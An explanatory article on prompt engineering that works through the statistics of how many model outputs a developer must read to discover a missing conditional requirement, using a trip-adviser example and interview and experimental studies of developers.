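# How many model outputs must be read to find a conditional requirement: the sample-size arithmetic of rare violations

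## Prompts, requirements and how developers check outputs

A large language model is a program that takes text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. Companies build products such as customer-service assistants, travel planners and meeting summarisers by writing a prompt once and storing it in their software, which sends it to the model along with whatever each customer types. Developers seldom know at the outset everything the prompt should contain. Many find out by running it, reading some of the replies and correcting what looks wrong. This raises the question of how many replies a person must read before a missing instruction shows up. One is enough if the instruction matters to every customer and the model always gets it wrong, but the number can be far more than anybody reads if the instruction matters to a minority of customers and the model often does the right thing unasked.

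### What a developer's prompt has to do

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts*, call a stored prompt of this kind a "prompt program". The developer writes it in advance, and it runs later on varying inputs. Their example is a prompt on a video-conferencing platform that takes a meeting transcript and an attendee's name, and returns that person's tasks and deadlines. They exclude a prompt that a developer types into a chatbot to ask about one particular error message, because it takes no variable input and only has to work for one case.

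Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Prompts Don't Say* that a person chatting with a model succeeds as soon as one reply in the conversation is satisfactory. If a reply is poor, they can rephrase and try again. But a developer's prompt has to work for future users, on subjects the developer may never have thought about, and the developer can't step in to rephrase it when a reply is poor.

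Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a trip adviser. Its prompt tells the model to recommend destinations, activities and places to eat that suit the user's budget, dates and interests. The model should keep a friendly tone, ask about ambiguous preferences and stay away from bookings and payments. A user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. The prompt doesn't tell the model to mention entry rules or warn that the weather might spoil part of the plan. Suppose the people running this service need it to mention visa rules on international trips, warn about weather that could disrupt the itinerary, and never suggest dangerous activities. The visa and weather rules are among twenty requirements that Yang and colleagues compiled for the task and tested. They use the rule about dangerous activities as an example in their argument but did not measure it.

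Because of such failures, a traveller may be turned back at the border without the right visa, or book a mountain walk in a storm and lose at least the day. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2024 article in *WIRED* about an existing AI trip adviser that sent people on chaotic outings after failing to mention what the suggested activities required.

### Requirements, violations and underspecified prompts

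An output is the model's reply to one input. A *requirement* is a property that the developer or the users need an output to have, whether or not the prompt states it. A *global requirement* applies to every input. For example, a product description for an English-language shop must be in English whatever the product. A *conditional requirement* applies to only some inputs. The visa rule is conditional because it doesn't apply to trips within the user's own country, and the weather rule is conditional because it applies only when the weather could affect the plans. The ban on dangerous activities is global. Whether a conditional requirement applies is not always obvious, since a week in China is a foreign trip for a user from Leeds but not for one from Chengdu.

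A *violation* is an output that breaks a requirement that applies to its input. For example, an itinerary for a domestic trip that doesn't mention visas is not a violation if visa information is required only for international trips.

A prompt is *underspecified* when it omits a requirement that matters, so that inconsistent behaviours are all compatible with it. The trip adviser's prompt permits both a reply that explains the entry rules and one that ignores them. Underspecification does not guarantee a violation, since the model may well mention visas without being told to, perhaps in most replies. The gap is hard to find partly because a developer who happens to read one of these good replies has no reason to add an instruction.

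Conditional requirements are common once somebody looks for them. Yang and colleagues compiled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (trip advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code), and 40% of them were conditional. Their percentages imply that 21 of the 60 came from existing prompts, and only three of those were conditional. A language model proposed the other 39 by brainstorming or by criticising outputs, and 21 of those were conditional. This difference is weak evidence that developers mostly write down requirements that apply everywhere. The researchers used only one existing prompt per task, and in the brainstorming step they asked the model to think of forgotten reminders and warnings and to avoid universal rules, which would tilt its list towards conditional requirements anyway.

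### The usual way of writing a prompt

On the first afternoon of work on the trip adviser, the developer writes two sentences describing the task, types in a few requests (Paris in May, a long weekend by the sea) and reads the replies. One includes an offer to book a hotel, so the developer adds an instruction to avoid bookings. Another sounds stiff, so the developer adds a line about tone. After a few rounds the replies look good and the developer moves on to something else.

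*Ad-hoc inspection* here means the reading part of this loop, in which a developer looks at a handful of outputs, chosen without a plan, and revises the prompt when something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues think the loop arises because developers reasonably expect a model to fill gaps with common sense, as a person would, and so write down only what it gets wrong. The resulting prompt records the faults the developer happened to see, but leaves out anything that went right in those few outputs or never came up in them.

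*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of this way of working. Liang and colleagues report that its ten participants, who built chatbots with prompts, designed opportunistically, did not test systematically and wrote prompts that failed to generalise. The participants had no expertise in AI, so professional programmers might behave differently.

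### Evidence that developers work this way

Liang and colleagues' study, first circulated in 2024, suggests that they do not, or did not when participants were working with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers interviewed 20 developers from universities, large technology companies, start-ups and open-source projects for 45 minutes each. The median participant had written ten prompt programs. Eleven described starting with a basic prompt, then repeatedly running it, seeing unwanted behaviour and changing the wording. Thirteen judged outputs by hand. One of them had built a tool for summarising voice memos, and tested it by talking to his phone for about ten minutes and judging whether the summary made sense.

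Another of the thirteen developers ran a prompt manually on three or four examples, and on 50 to 100 cases once a proper evaluation existed, and said the larger set brought more confidence. A third developer said about 80% of requirements came from watching the model: "I knew what I wanted 20% of the time." A developer of educational software described thinking a prompt was really good, then trying it on "a completely different set of inputs and it's just terrible". Nine of the 20 supplemented their reading with automated tests. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so the counts don't show how common any of this was among developers at large, but they do show that it persisted among experienced developers.

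Later studies found the same habits elsewhere. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners in Korea who were building applications such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. Colleagues, testers and early users kept finding cases nobody had anticipated. For each one, the team typically added a rule to the prompt and quickly checked whether the change generalised. One practitioner said, "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts". The practitioners' collections of test cases were often informal.

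van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, offer a broader view. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 practitioners in fields including healthcare, law, education and the car industry, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Most of the participants built products on models they reached through a supplier's interface, and they had no dedicated evaluation staff of the kind a large laboratory has. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices:

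| Practice | What it involves | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| "Vibe checks" | Trying the system out and judging by feel, before any formal measure | 12 |
| User feedback | Thumbs up or down, interviews, watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Repeated review by specialists, such as lawyers checking legal accuracy | 15 |
| Automated tests | Standard metrics, public leaderboards, LLM judges | 13 |
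| Extracting criteria | Turning a vague aim such as "useful" into something testable | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking measures that the team can act on and explain | 14 |
| Systematising | Turning one-off checks into reusable tests | 11 |
| Alignment | Sessions to agree on what the evaluation is for | 13 |
| Documentation | Recording metrics, prompts and reference data for later use | 6 |
| Advocacy | Arguing inside the organisation for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

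An *LLM judge* is a language model used to check whether an output meets a stated requirement, and three of the 19 participants were using one. The twelve who described vibe checks treated them as the first line of evaluation, and van der Maden and colleagues defend the practice as a sensible adaptation to unpredictable software. Only three participants could explain with any clarity what they did during such a check, so it is hard to know what the others read, or how much of it. One difficulty the researchers recorded was testing only the "happy path", the ordinary requests where everything goes as intended. A developer who does that will rarely see a case where a conditional requirement applies. Eleven participants were trying to make their informal checks systematic, and most said they had not got as far as they wanted.

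*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of prevalence than interviews with 19 people, or five. It combines a survey covering 86 AI agents in production or pilot use with 20 case studies, all from April to November 2025. An agent here is a system in which a model carries out several steps of a task, often with software tools. Of those who answered the question about prompts, 34% wrote them entirely by hand and another 45% drafted them by hand with a language model's help. Only 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically. About half the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), though some exceeded 10,000.

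Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used LLM judges, with many doing both. "People checking outputs" includes an engineer who approves each action of a live system, which is far more thorough than glancing at four replies. Fifteen of the 20 case-study teams had no benchmark set, meaning a curated collection of tasks with expected answers. Even so, Pan and colleagues establish that hand-written prompts and human reading were still the norm in deployed systems a year after the first interviews circulated.

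In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how common informal checking is. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical, about "vibe-testing", which they define as judging a model informally by trying one's own prompts and tasks on it. About 82% had done it. Asked whether they had a regular set of test prompts, 51% said they improvised and 10% said they had a consistent set. In a separate question about what they typically did, 39% mentioned a small set of personal test prompts and 39% mentioned rerunning the same prompt to see whether the answer was stable.

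Most of those respondents were choosing between models rather than testing a prompt as developers do, and volunteers for a survey on vibe-testing are presumably keener on it than most people. Still, their habits would work badly for testing prompts. Running the same domestic request through the trip adviser ten times shows how much the replies vary, but it cannot show what happens when a trip involves visas.

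The newer studies confirm the older one on the main point, that people still find out what a prompt lacks largely by reading outputs, but they also show more automated checking. The most concrete figure for how many outputs a developer reads before revising still comes from one person, who read three or four.

### How a requirement escapes the reader

Yang and colleagues give three reasons why reading a few outputs misses requirements, and the trip adviser has an example of each.

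If the developer's trial requests are all for domestic trips, the visa rule never applies, so no reply can violate it, however poor the prompt. A requirement's *relevance rate*, *r*, is the share of inputs to which it applies. For a global requirement, *r* is 1.

By contrast, the requirement to avoid dangerous activities applies to every itinerary, so each reply the developer reads tests it. But a model that suggests dangerous activities will probably do so only rarely, and the handful of replies the developer reads will almost certainly be fine. The *violation rate*, *v*, is the share of outputs that break a requirement among those to which it applies. A requirement with a low *v* can still be important, because even a rare violation of a safety rule can hurt somebody.

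A developer may read an output that violates the weather rule and miss the violation, because the itinerary reads well and the fault is a missing sentence. To spot it, the reader has to know that typhoons can reach the south coast of China in July, and to think of that while reading. Yang and colleagues give the example of an itinerary whose sights should be close together, which few readers could verify without a map. The *noticing rate*, *d*, is the chance that a reader recognises a violation in an output that contains one.

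All three can affect a single requirement. The visa rule applies only to some trips, the model may follow it most of the time, and a reader who has never needed a visa could easily overlook the omission. Together, the rates determine the *discovery rate*, *q*, which is the chance that reading one more output reveals the requirement.

To convert that chance into a number of outputs, Yang and colleagues assume that each reading is a *Bernoulli trial*, an event with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability, independent of the other trials. For example, each roll of a die either gives a six or doesn't, and the chance of a six is one in six regardless of earlier rolls. Four rolls without a six are very weak evidence that the die has no six on it.

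Reading outputs is like rolling a die, where each output is a roll and discovering the requirement is a six. A developer who reads four good replies from the trip adviser has rolled four times without a six, except that the chance per roll is unknown and may be much smaller than one in six. The comparison holds only if the prompt, the model and the mix of requests stay the same throughout and the requests are not near-copies of one another. Under those conditions, a short formula converts the discovery rate into the number of outputs a developer has to read.

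## Calculating how many outputs must be read

### The chance that one output reveals the requirement

Suppose 1,000 people send the trip adviser a request and a fifth of them want to go abroad. The visa rule applies to those 200 replies. If the model leaves the entry rules out of half of them, 100 replies violate the rule. A developer who reads all 1,000 replies and recognises half of the violations will spot 50. The chance that a randomly picked reply reveals the missing instruction is therefore 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

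With rates in place of head counts, the calculation is:

*q* = *r* × *v* × *d*

Here the relevance rate *r* is 0.2, the violation rate *v* is 0.5 and the noticing rate *d* is 0.5, so the discovery rate *q* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The rates can be multiplied even if they are related, because *v* is a share of the relevant outputs only and *d* is a share of the violations only.

None of the rates can exceed 1, so *q* cannot be larger than the smallest of them. A developer who knows only one rate therefore still has an upper limit on *q*. For example, one of the twenty requirements that Yang and colleagues compiled for the trip adviser is that a reply should refer to local regulations or park rules when these apply. If one request in fifty involves a place with such rules, *q* is at most 0.02, even if the model omits them every time and the developer always notices.

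### From one output to many

A developer misses a requirement if none of the outputs they read reveals it. Each output has probability 1 − *q* of not revealing it, so if the outputs are independent, the probability that none of *N* outputs reveals it is (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* = 0.1, the chance of missing the requirement is 90% after one output, 81% after two, 73% after three and 35% after ten.

Let *P* be the probability of discovery that the developer wants, such as 0.95. The chance of finding nothing in *N* outputs must then be no more than 1 − *P*:

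(1 − *q*)^*N* ≤ 1 − *P*

Taking logarithms of both sides brings *N* down from the exponent:

*N* × log(1 − *q*) ≤ log(1 − *P*)

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so dividing both sides by log(1 − *q*) reverses the inequality:

*N* ≥ log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *q*)

The logarithms can be in any base, as long as both use the same one. The answer is rarely a whole number, so the developer rounds it up. In a spreadsheet, the formula =ROUNDUP(LN(1-0.95)/LN(1-0.1),0) returns 29, the number of outputs needed for a 95% chance when *q* is 0.1.

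Yang and colleagues give this formula for prompts in Appendix B of their paper. Usability researchers had already used it to decide how many people should test a product, as Lewis and Sauro explain in *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies*.

*P* is the probability, before any reading starts, that a developer will recognise at least one violation, which is enough to reveal the requirement. If 100 developers each read enough outputs for *P* = 0.95, about 95 of them would recognise a violation and about five would not. *P* is not the share of violations that a developer finds.

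### Three examples

Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs must be read to find a conditional requirement that applies to 20% of inputs, if the model violates it half the time and the reader always notices a violation. The discovery rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, and the formula gives log(0.05) / log(0.9) = 28.4. They write that a developer must inspect "more than 29" examples, but 29 are enough for a 95% chance of discovery. The chance is 94.8% after 28 outputs and 95.3% after 29.

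These rates could describe the visa rule if the developer was once refused boarding for lacking a visa and now checks every itinerary for entry rules. A developer who notices only half of the omissions has a discovery rate of 0.05, as in the calculation with 1,000 requests, and needs to read 59 outputs.

For the ban on dangerous activities, *r* is 1. Suppose the model suggests something dangerous in 1% of itineraries and the developer recognises the danger in 80% of those. Then *q* is 0.008, and the developer must read 373 itineraries for a 95% chance of discovering the problem. Even a developer who recognised every dangerous suggestion would still need to read 299, mainly because the model makes them so rarely.

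If each itinerary takes three minutes to read, 29 take about an hour and a half, 59 about three hours, and 373 nearly 19 hours. The rates in these examples are illustrative but not extreme, and even the easiest case requires reading about seven times as many outputs as a glance at four replies would cover.

### How the number grows as the discovery rate falls

The table gives the number of outputs a developer must read for three target probabilities. It also shows the average number read up to and including the first discovery, and the result of a shortcut for the 95% target.

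| Discovery rate *q* | Average until discovery, 1/*q* | Outputs for a 50% chance | Outputs for a 95% chance | Outputs for a 99% chance | Shortcut for 95%, 3/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 14 | 59 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 35 | 149 | 228 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |

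If one request in fifty involves park rules, the row for *q* = 0.02 gives the minimum number of outputs to read. A developer needs at least 149 randomly chosen outputs for a 95% chance of discovering the missing instruction about those rules, even if the model gets every such request wrong and the reader notices every error.

The shortcut *N* ≈ 3/*q* works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *q* is close to −*q* when *q* is small (−0.0513 for *q* = 0.05). The shortcut always slightly overestimates *N*, so a developer who uses it reads one or a few more outputs than necessary. For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the developer must read about 50% more outputs. The statistical rule of three uses the same approximation. *First time seeing a rare event* gives this rule as an upper limit of about 3/*N* on the rate of an event that has not appeared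 in *N* observations.

On average, the developer must read 1/*q* outputs to find the requirement, far fewer than the 95% figure. To derive this, let *W* be the average. The developer always reads one output. With probability 1 − *q*, it reveals nothing, and the developer still has an average of *W* outputs to read. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *q*) × *W*, which gives *W* = 1/*q*.

A developer who wants to be fairly sure of finding the requirement must plan to read about three times the average number of outputs needed to find it. With *q* = 0.1 the average is ten outputs, but a developer who stops at ten has only a 65% chance of finding the requirement. Many developers would find it within the first few outputs, and a minority would need 30 or 40, which pulls the average up.

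Nor does a run of good outputs make a violation overdue. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and a developer who planned to read 29 outputs has found nothing in the first 20. The remaining nine offer a 61% chance of discovery. To have a 95% chance from that point on, the developer would need another 29, the same as at the beginning. (In practice the developer doesn't know *q*, and 20 clean outputs are some reason to think it is lower than 0.1.)

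The number of outputs to read is roughly 3/*q*, and *q* is the product of three rates, so halving any one of them roughly doubles the reading. Finding the visa rule took 29 outputs when the reader noticed every violation and 59 when the reader noticed half. If a new version of the model forgets the entry rules on a quarter of foreign trips instead of half, *q* falls to 0.025 and the less observant reader needs 119 outputs. The new version gives half as many travellers a bad reply, but this makes the gap in the prompt harder to find.

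Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated the same two numbers in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They were looking for flaws in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers test AI agents, by reading transcripts of agents attempting the tasks. If a flaw appears in 5% of transcripts, their calculation gives 59 transcripts for a reader who catches every instance and 119 for one who catches half. Before checking began, they cautiously guessed that people would catch 80% of instances and an automated scanner 50%, which gave about 75 transcripts for people and 120 for the scanner.

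Mohl and colleagues also assume that someone confirms each suspected flaw, so false alarms never count as discoveries. The calculation for prompts needs the same assumption because *q* covers only real violations. A developer who mistakes a good itinerary for a bad one may add a pointless instruction, but the mistake doesn't help them find the visa rule.

The bottom row of the table matters even though hardly anybody will spend the 150 hours or so it would take to read 2,995 itineraries at three minutes each. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people now use language models so widely that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen in public use. If the trip adviser answers 10,000 requests a day, a fault in one reply per thousand reaches about ten people every day.

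The number of people affected depends only on *r* × *v*, since a bad reply harms the user whether or not a developer would have recognised it. If 1% of itineraries contain a dangerous suggestion, 100 of those 10,000 people receive one each day. A subtle fault can therefore affect many users and still have a low discovery rate.

### What a fixed reading habit catches

Few developers start from a target probability. More often they have a habit, such as trying a handful of requests after each change, and the useful calculation is what that habit is likely to find. The same equation, rearranged, gives the chance of discovery after *N* outputs:

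*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

| Discovery rate *q* | 4 outputs | 10 outputs | 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 40% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 8% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1% | 5% |

The developer whom Liang and colleagues interviewed tried a prompt on three or four examples, which corresponds at best to the first column. Reading four outputs will usually expose a fault that appears in one reply in three. But a reader of four outputs will miss a requirement with *q* = 0.1 about two times in three, and one with *q* = 0.01 96% of the time. Reading 50 outputs almost guarantees finding the requirement with *q* = 0.1, but the reader is still more likely to miss the one with *q* = 0.01 than to find it.

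For a developer who reads *N* outputs, the smallest discovery rate *q* that gives a 95% chance of discovering a requirement is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). This is 0.53 for four outputs, 0.26 for ten, and 0.058 for 50. Since *q* cannot exceed *r*, reading four randomly chosen outputs cannot give a 95% chance of discovering a requirement that applies to fewer than about half of the inputs, even if the model breaks it at every opportunity and the reader notices every violation. Most conditional requirements on the trip adviser's list presumably apply less often than that.

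*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) provides a little evidence from people who read 10 or 50 outputs at a time. Twenty participants each wrote a prompt to make a model label tweets on a five-point scale of sentiment. They had no answer key. In each of at least four rounds, they ran the prompt, looked at a sample of the labels and revised the wording. Label accuracy improved for six of the ten participants who saw 50 tweets per round and three of the ten who saw 10, measured against labels that each participant assigned by hand at the end of the session.

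The difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but with ten people in each group it could easily be luck. The study also measured more than discovery, because a participant could see a wrong label, understand why it was wrong and still write an instruction that made other labels worse. Four of the ten people who saw 50 tweets per round failed to improve, so reading more outputs was not enough.

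### When a developer waits for a second sighting

So far, a single recognised violation has counted as a discovery, but some developers may want more. Replies vary between runs, so a developer who sees one itinerary without entry rules might put it down to chance and add an instruction only after seeing another.

A developer who wants two sightings falls short in two cases: when *N* outputs produce no recognised violation, and when they produce exactly one. The first case has probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, as before. For the second, the violation may turn up in any of the *N* outputs, and the other *N* − 1 must reveal nothing, so the probability is *N* × *q* × (1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1). The chance of at least two sightings is what remains:

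*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N* − *N* × *q* × (1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1)

A developer can find *N* by increasing it in a spreadsheet until *P* passes the target, since logarithms don't isolate *N* in this formula. With *q* = 0.1, 45 outputs give 94.8% and 46 give 95.2%, so the developer needs 46 instead of 29. With *q* = 0.01, the number rises from 299 to 473. For small discovery rates, the shortcut becomes about 4.7/*q* instead of 3/*q*, so requiring a second sighting means reading nearly 60% more outputs.

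The effect is much worse when few outputs are read. Someone who reads four outputs has a 34% chance of seeing a *q* = 0.1 requirement violated at least once, but only a 5% chance of seeing it violated at least twice. A developer who reads four replies and ignores one-off faults will almost never learn about the visa rule.

In *How Many People Do You Need to See Trip on Your Carpet*, Lewis and Sauro argue that one sighting is enough to establish that a problem exists. If a guest at a party trips on the edge of the carpet, the host doesn't need to see a second guest trip before believing that the carpet is a hazard. The host only has to decide whether the hazard is serious enough to fix. Lewis and Sauro add that sample size still matters before the party, when nobody has yet spotted the hazard.

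Their argument applies fairly well to prompts. If a model leaves out the entry rules even once, the prompt allows that omission. If an itinerary sends a family along an unfenced cliff path, one sighting is surely enough, and 373 remains the right number for that requirement. The case for a second sighting is stronger when the developer is unsure whether there is a requirement at all. For example, a single itinerary may lack a weather warning only because the weather is usually fine that week.

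Even then, rerunning the request that produced the suspicious reply is quicker than waiting for another violation to turn up at random, because the requirement definitely applies to that request. If the model leaves out the entry rules on half of its attempts, five reruns have a 97% chance of producing at least one more omission, and a developer who is looking for it will probably see it.

### Finding every missing requirement

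A prompt may omit many requirements, and a developer would like to find all of them. Yang and colleagues compiled 20 for each task, so suppose the trip adviser's prompt omits 20, each with a discovery rate of 0.1. Suppose also that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. A single output can reveal more than one omission, since an itinerary might lack both a visa reminder and a weather warning.

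After *N* outputs, the developer has found any particular requirement with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance of having found all *K* of them is that number multiplied by itself *K* times:

*P* = (1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*)^*K*

Reading 29 outputs gives a 95.3% chance of finding a given requirement, but the chance of finding all 20 is 0.953 to the power of 20, or only 38%. The developer will probably miss at least one, though the average number missed is only about one. Whether that is acceptable depends on which requirement is missed, which the developer cannot know.

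Solving the equation for *N* gives:

*N* ≥ log(1 − *P*^(1/*K*)) / log(1 − *q*)

With *K* = 20 and *q* = 0.1, a developer must read 57 outputs for a 95% chance of finding all 20 requirements. Each requirement then has a 99.75% chance of being found, which is about what is needed for the chance of finding all 20 to reach 95%. Seeing each requirement violated at least twice, with the same 95% chance, takes 79 outputs.

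Finding 20 requirements takes only about twice as much reading as finding one, because each additional output simultaneously lowers the chance of missing each one. Doubling the list to 40 requirements raises the number of outputs only from 57 to 64. The length of the list matters much less than the discovery rates. If all 20 requirements had a discovery rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the developer would need to read nearly 600 outputs instead of 57.

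Which requirements a developer finds in a short reading depends largely on luck. If two developers each read a different set of four outputs from the same prompt, each would find about seven of the 20 requirements on average, but they would have only two or three in common. They could easily form different ideas of what the prompt lacked.

A usability experiment shows how much small samples can differ. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) had 60 people try out a product, then drew random groups from them to see what share of the problems each group would have revealed. Some groups of five revealed 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten revealed 80%, and the worst group of 20 revealed 95%.

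## Estimating how often a requirement applies and is violated

### Planning for a requirement nobody has thought of

A developer looking for missing requirements doesn't know their discovery rates, because measuring how often the trip adviser omits visa rules requires already knowing that visa rules matter. A developer who knows that can add the requirement to the prompt without reading any more outputs.

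The developer can avoid this circularity by borrowing rates from requirements they already know about. If the model skips visa rules on half of foreign trips, half is a reasonable first guess for vaccination rules, which apply to some of the same trips. Such guesses tend to be optimistic, because the requirements found by reading outputs are mostly those with high discovery rates, and those still hidden are presumably rarer or subtler. A list made by brainstorming is less affected by this bias.

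The other way is to plan for the smallest fault worth catching. The developer decides what share of replies a fault must affect before it matters, which sets the minimum *r* × *v*, and multiplies that share by a guess at the noticing rate to get *q*. Suppose the people running the trip adviser want to catch any fault that affects at least one reply in 50, and expect to notice half of the violations. Then *q* is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and they need to read 299 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing at least one violation. If they want to catch a fault that affects one reply in 1,000, *q* is 0.0005 and they need 5,990 outputs, far more than anybody will read.

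This second approach is a better basis for a reading plan because it requires only a decision about harm and no knowledge of the hidden requirement. The limit should be much lower for dangerous activities than for a stiff tone. Borrowed rates still help in judging how much a plan is likely to find.

A model can also propose requirements for the developer to measure. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, took ten programming tasks whose instructions each left one known question open. When a model reviewed the instructions, tests and finished code together, it named the open question in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the instructions for gaps, it named the question in all 30, but the median review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the open question. A model can therefore propose candidates easily, but the developer still has to find out which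 of them matter.

### Estimating the relevance rate from real requests

To estimate *r* for a known requirement, a developer takes a random sample of real inputs, decides whether the requirement applies to each one, and divides the number of inputs it applies to by the sample size. This doesn't require running the model, and a request is usually much quicker to read than an itinerary. The estimate stays valid when the developer changes the prompt or the model, but not when the customers change.

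Suppose 40 of 200 requests are for foreign trips, so the estimated rate *r* is 20%. A rough 95% margin of error is 2 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of inputs. Here it is 5.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 14% and 26%. If the model omits the visa rules half the time and the reader always notices, the developer needs 29 outputs at the estimated rate and between 22 and 42 across that range, which is precise enough for planning.

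A sample of 200 is less informative about rare conditions. If none of the requests involves a park with its own rules, the relevance rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three.

Some requests lack the information needed to label them, such as the user's home country. The developer can label these "unknown" and calculate *r* twice, once counting them all as relevant and once counting none of them.

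A language model can do the labelling. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to select test inputs for their trip-advice task. It labelled whether each of 800 examples from a public collection of travel conversations asked for recommendations, itineraries or tips, and accepted 248 (31%). A developer could estimate *r* in the same way by asking a model whether each request involves a foreign trip.

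Labelling errors matter most when *r* is small. If a requirement applies to 2% of requests and the model wrongly flags 5% of the others, the apparent rate is about 7%, more than three times the true one. A person should check the flagged requests, which are few when the condition is rare. Checking a smaller random sample of the rest would show whether the model is missing requests where the requirement applies.

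Before launch, there are no real requests to sample. Yang and colleagues used public datasets instead: the travel conversations, a set of Amazon products, and Python code from a collection of software changes. A developer can do the same, but the choice of data affects *r*. For example, the researchers kept only code files with more than 90 lines, which probably contain error handling more often than the snippets a beginner would paste in. A requirement to explain error handling would then seem to apply more often than it does.

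Business records may give a more accurate estimate. A travel company knows what share of its bookings are foreign, and its customer-service emails show what people ask about. The developer's trial requests are the worst source, since they contain only situations the developer thought of. If the evidence gives a range for *r*, it is safer to plan with the low end, which requires more reading, and replace the guess after a few weeks of real use.

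### How often models break requirements that the prompt omits

The best evidence on violations comes from Yang and colleagues, because they tested their 60 requirements (20 for each of three tasks) both with and without an instruction in the prompt. Three people reviewed the candidate requirements for each task, and the researchers kept those that at least one of them considered important.

The researchers collected 200 inputs per task, using 100 for development and reporting results on the other 100. Each prompt contained a one-line description of the task and 10 of its 20 requirements. They arranged the requirements in a circle and chose 10 consecutive ones for each prompt, moving the starting point one place at a time, so each requirement appeared in 10 prompts and was missing from 10 others. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

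Either a short Python program or an LLM judge following a written plan checked whether each output met each of the 20 requirements. One person reviewed 1,095 verdicts and agreed with 95.6%.

Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which outputs satisfied it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But the models often did the right thing anyway. In 41.1% of cases (a case being one requirement under one prompt and one model), at least 98% of outputs met a requirement that the prompt did not mention. Yang and colleagues describe these as requirements that the model could guess. The share varied widely by type:

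| Type of requirement | Cases where at least 98% of outputs met it without being told |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Global | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| From existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From a model's brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From a model's criticism of outputs | 21.5% |

Models guessed conditional requirements less than half as often as global ones. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers compiled the list, since a language model suggested most of the conditional requirements, some of them after it was shown mistakes in outputs. In a statistical analysis that controlled for each requirement's source and category, conditional requirements still scored about nine percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference.

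The figure for existing prompts suggests that developers spend many of their instructions on things the model would do anyway.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. With 100 test inputs, a score of 98% allows only two failures, so a checker that wrongly failed three good outputs would move a perfectly met requirement out of the "guessed" group. The human reviewer disagreed with 4.4% of verdicts, but the reviewed sample deliberately included as many failures as possible, up to half of the outputs for each requirement.

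Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning. Outputs satisfied 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones, and models guessed an unstated requirement in 25.1% of cases. The gap between stated and unstated requirements was similar to that in the original three tasks, but models guessed correctly less often. The violation rate also depends on the rest of the prompt. In the original tasks, the score for an unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice that for stated ones.

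### What a high score hides when a requirement seldom applies

The checkers marked a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. An itinerary for a domestic trip therefore passed the visa check even though it said nothing about visas. As a result, the measured failure rate is not *v* but *r* × *v*, and the score *S* is 1 − *r* × *v*. Rearranging gives:

*v* = (1 − *S*) / *r*

If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, a score of 98% allows violations in 0.02 / 0.2 = 10% of the cases that matter. The same score allows more violations the less often a requirement applies:

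| Relevance rate *r* | Violation rate *v* behind a score of 98% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 100% |

If a requirement applies to one input in fifty, a model that never meets it still scores 98% and is counted as having guessed it. Some of the 22.9% may be cases like this, so the gap between conditional and global requirements is probably wider than the experiment measured.

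However, *r* × *v* is what a developer needs to calculate how much to read, since *q* is that product multiplied by *d*. In the other 77.1% of cases, the model failed an unstated conditional requirement on more than 2% of all inputs. If a developer's requests and model resembled those in the experiment, reading 149 outputs would give at least a 95% chance of finding any given one of these requirements, provided the reader noticed every violation. A reader who noticed half would need 299. This is perhaps the most useful borrowed estimate available, but it covers only about three-quarters of the conditional cases, and they come from older models.

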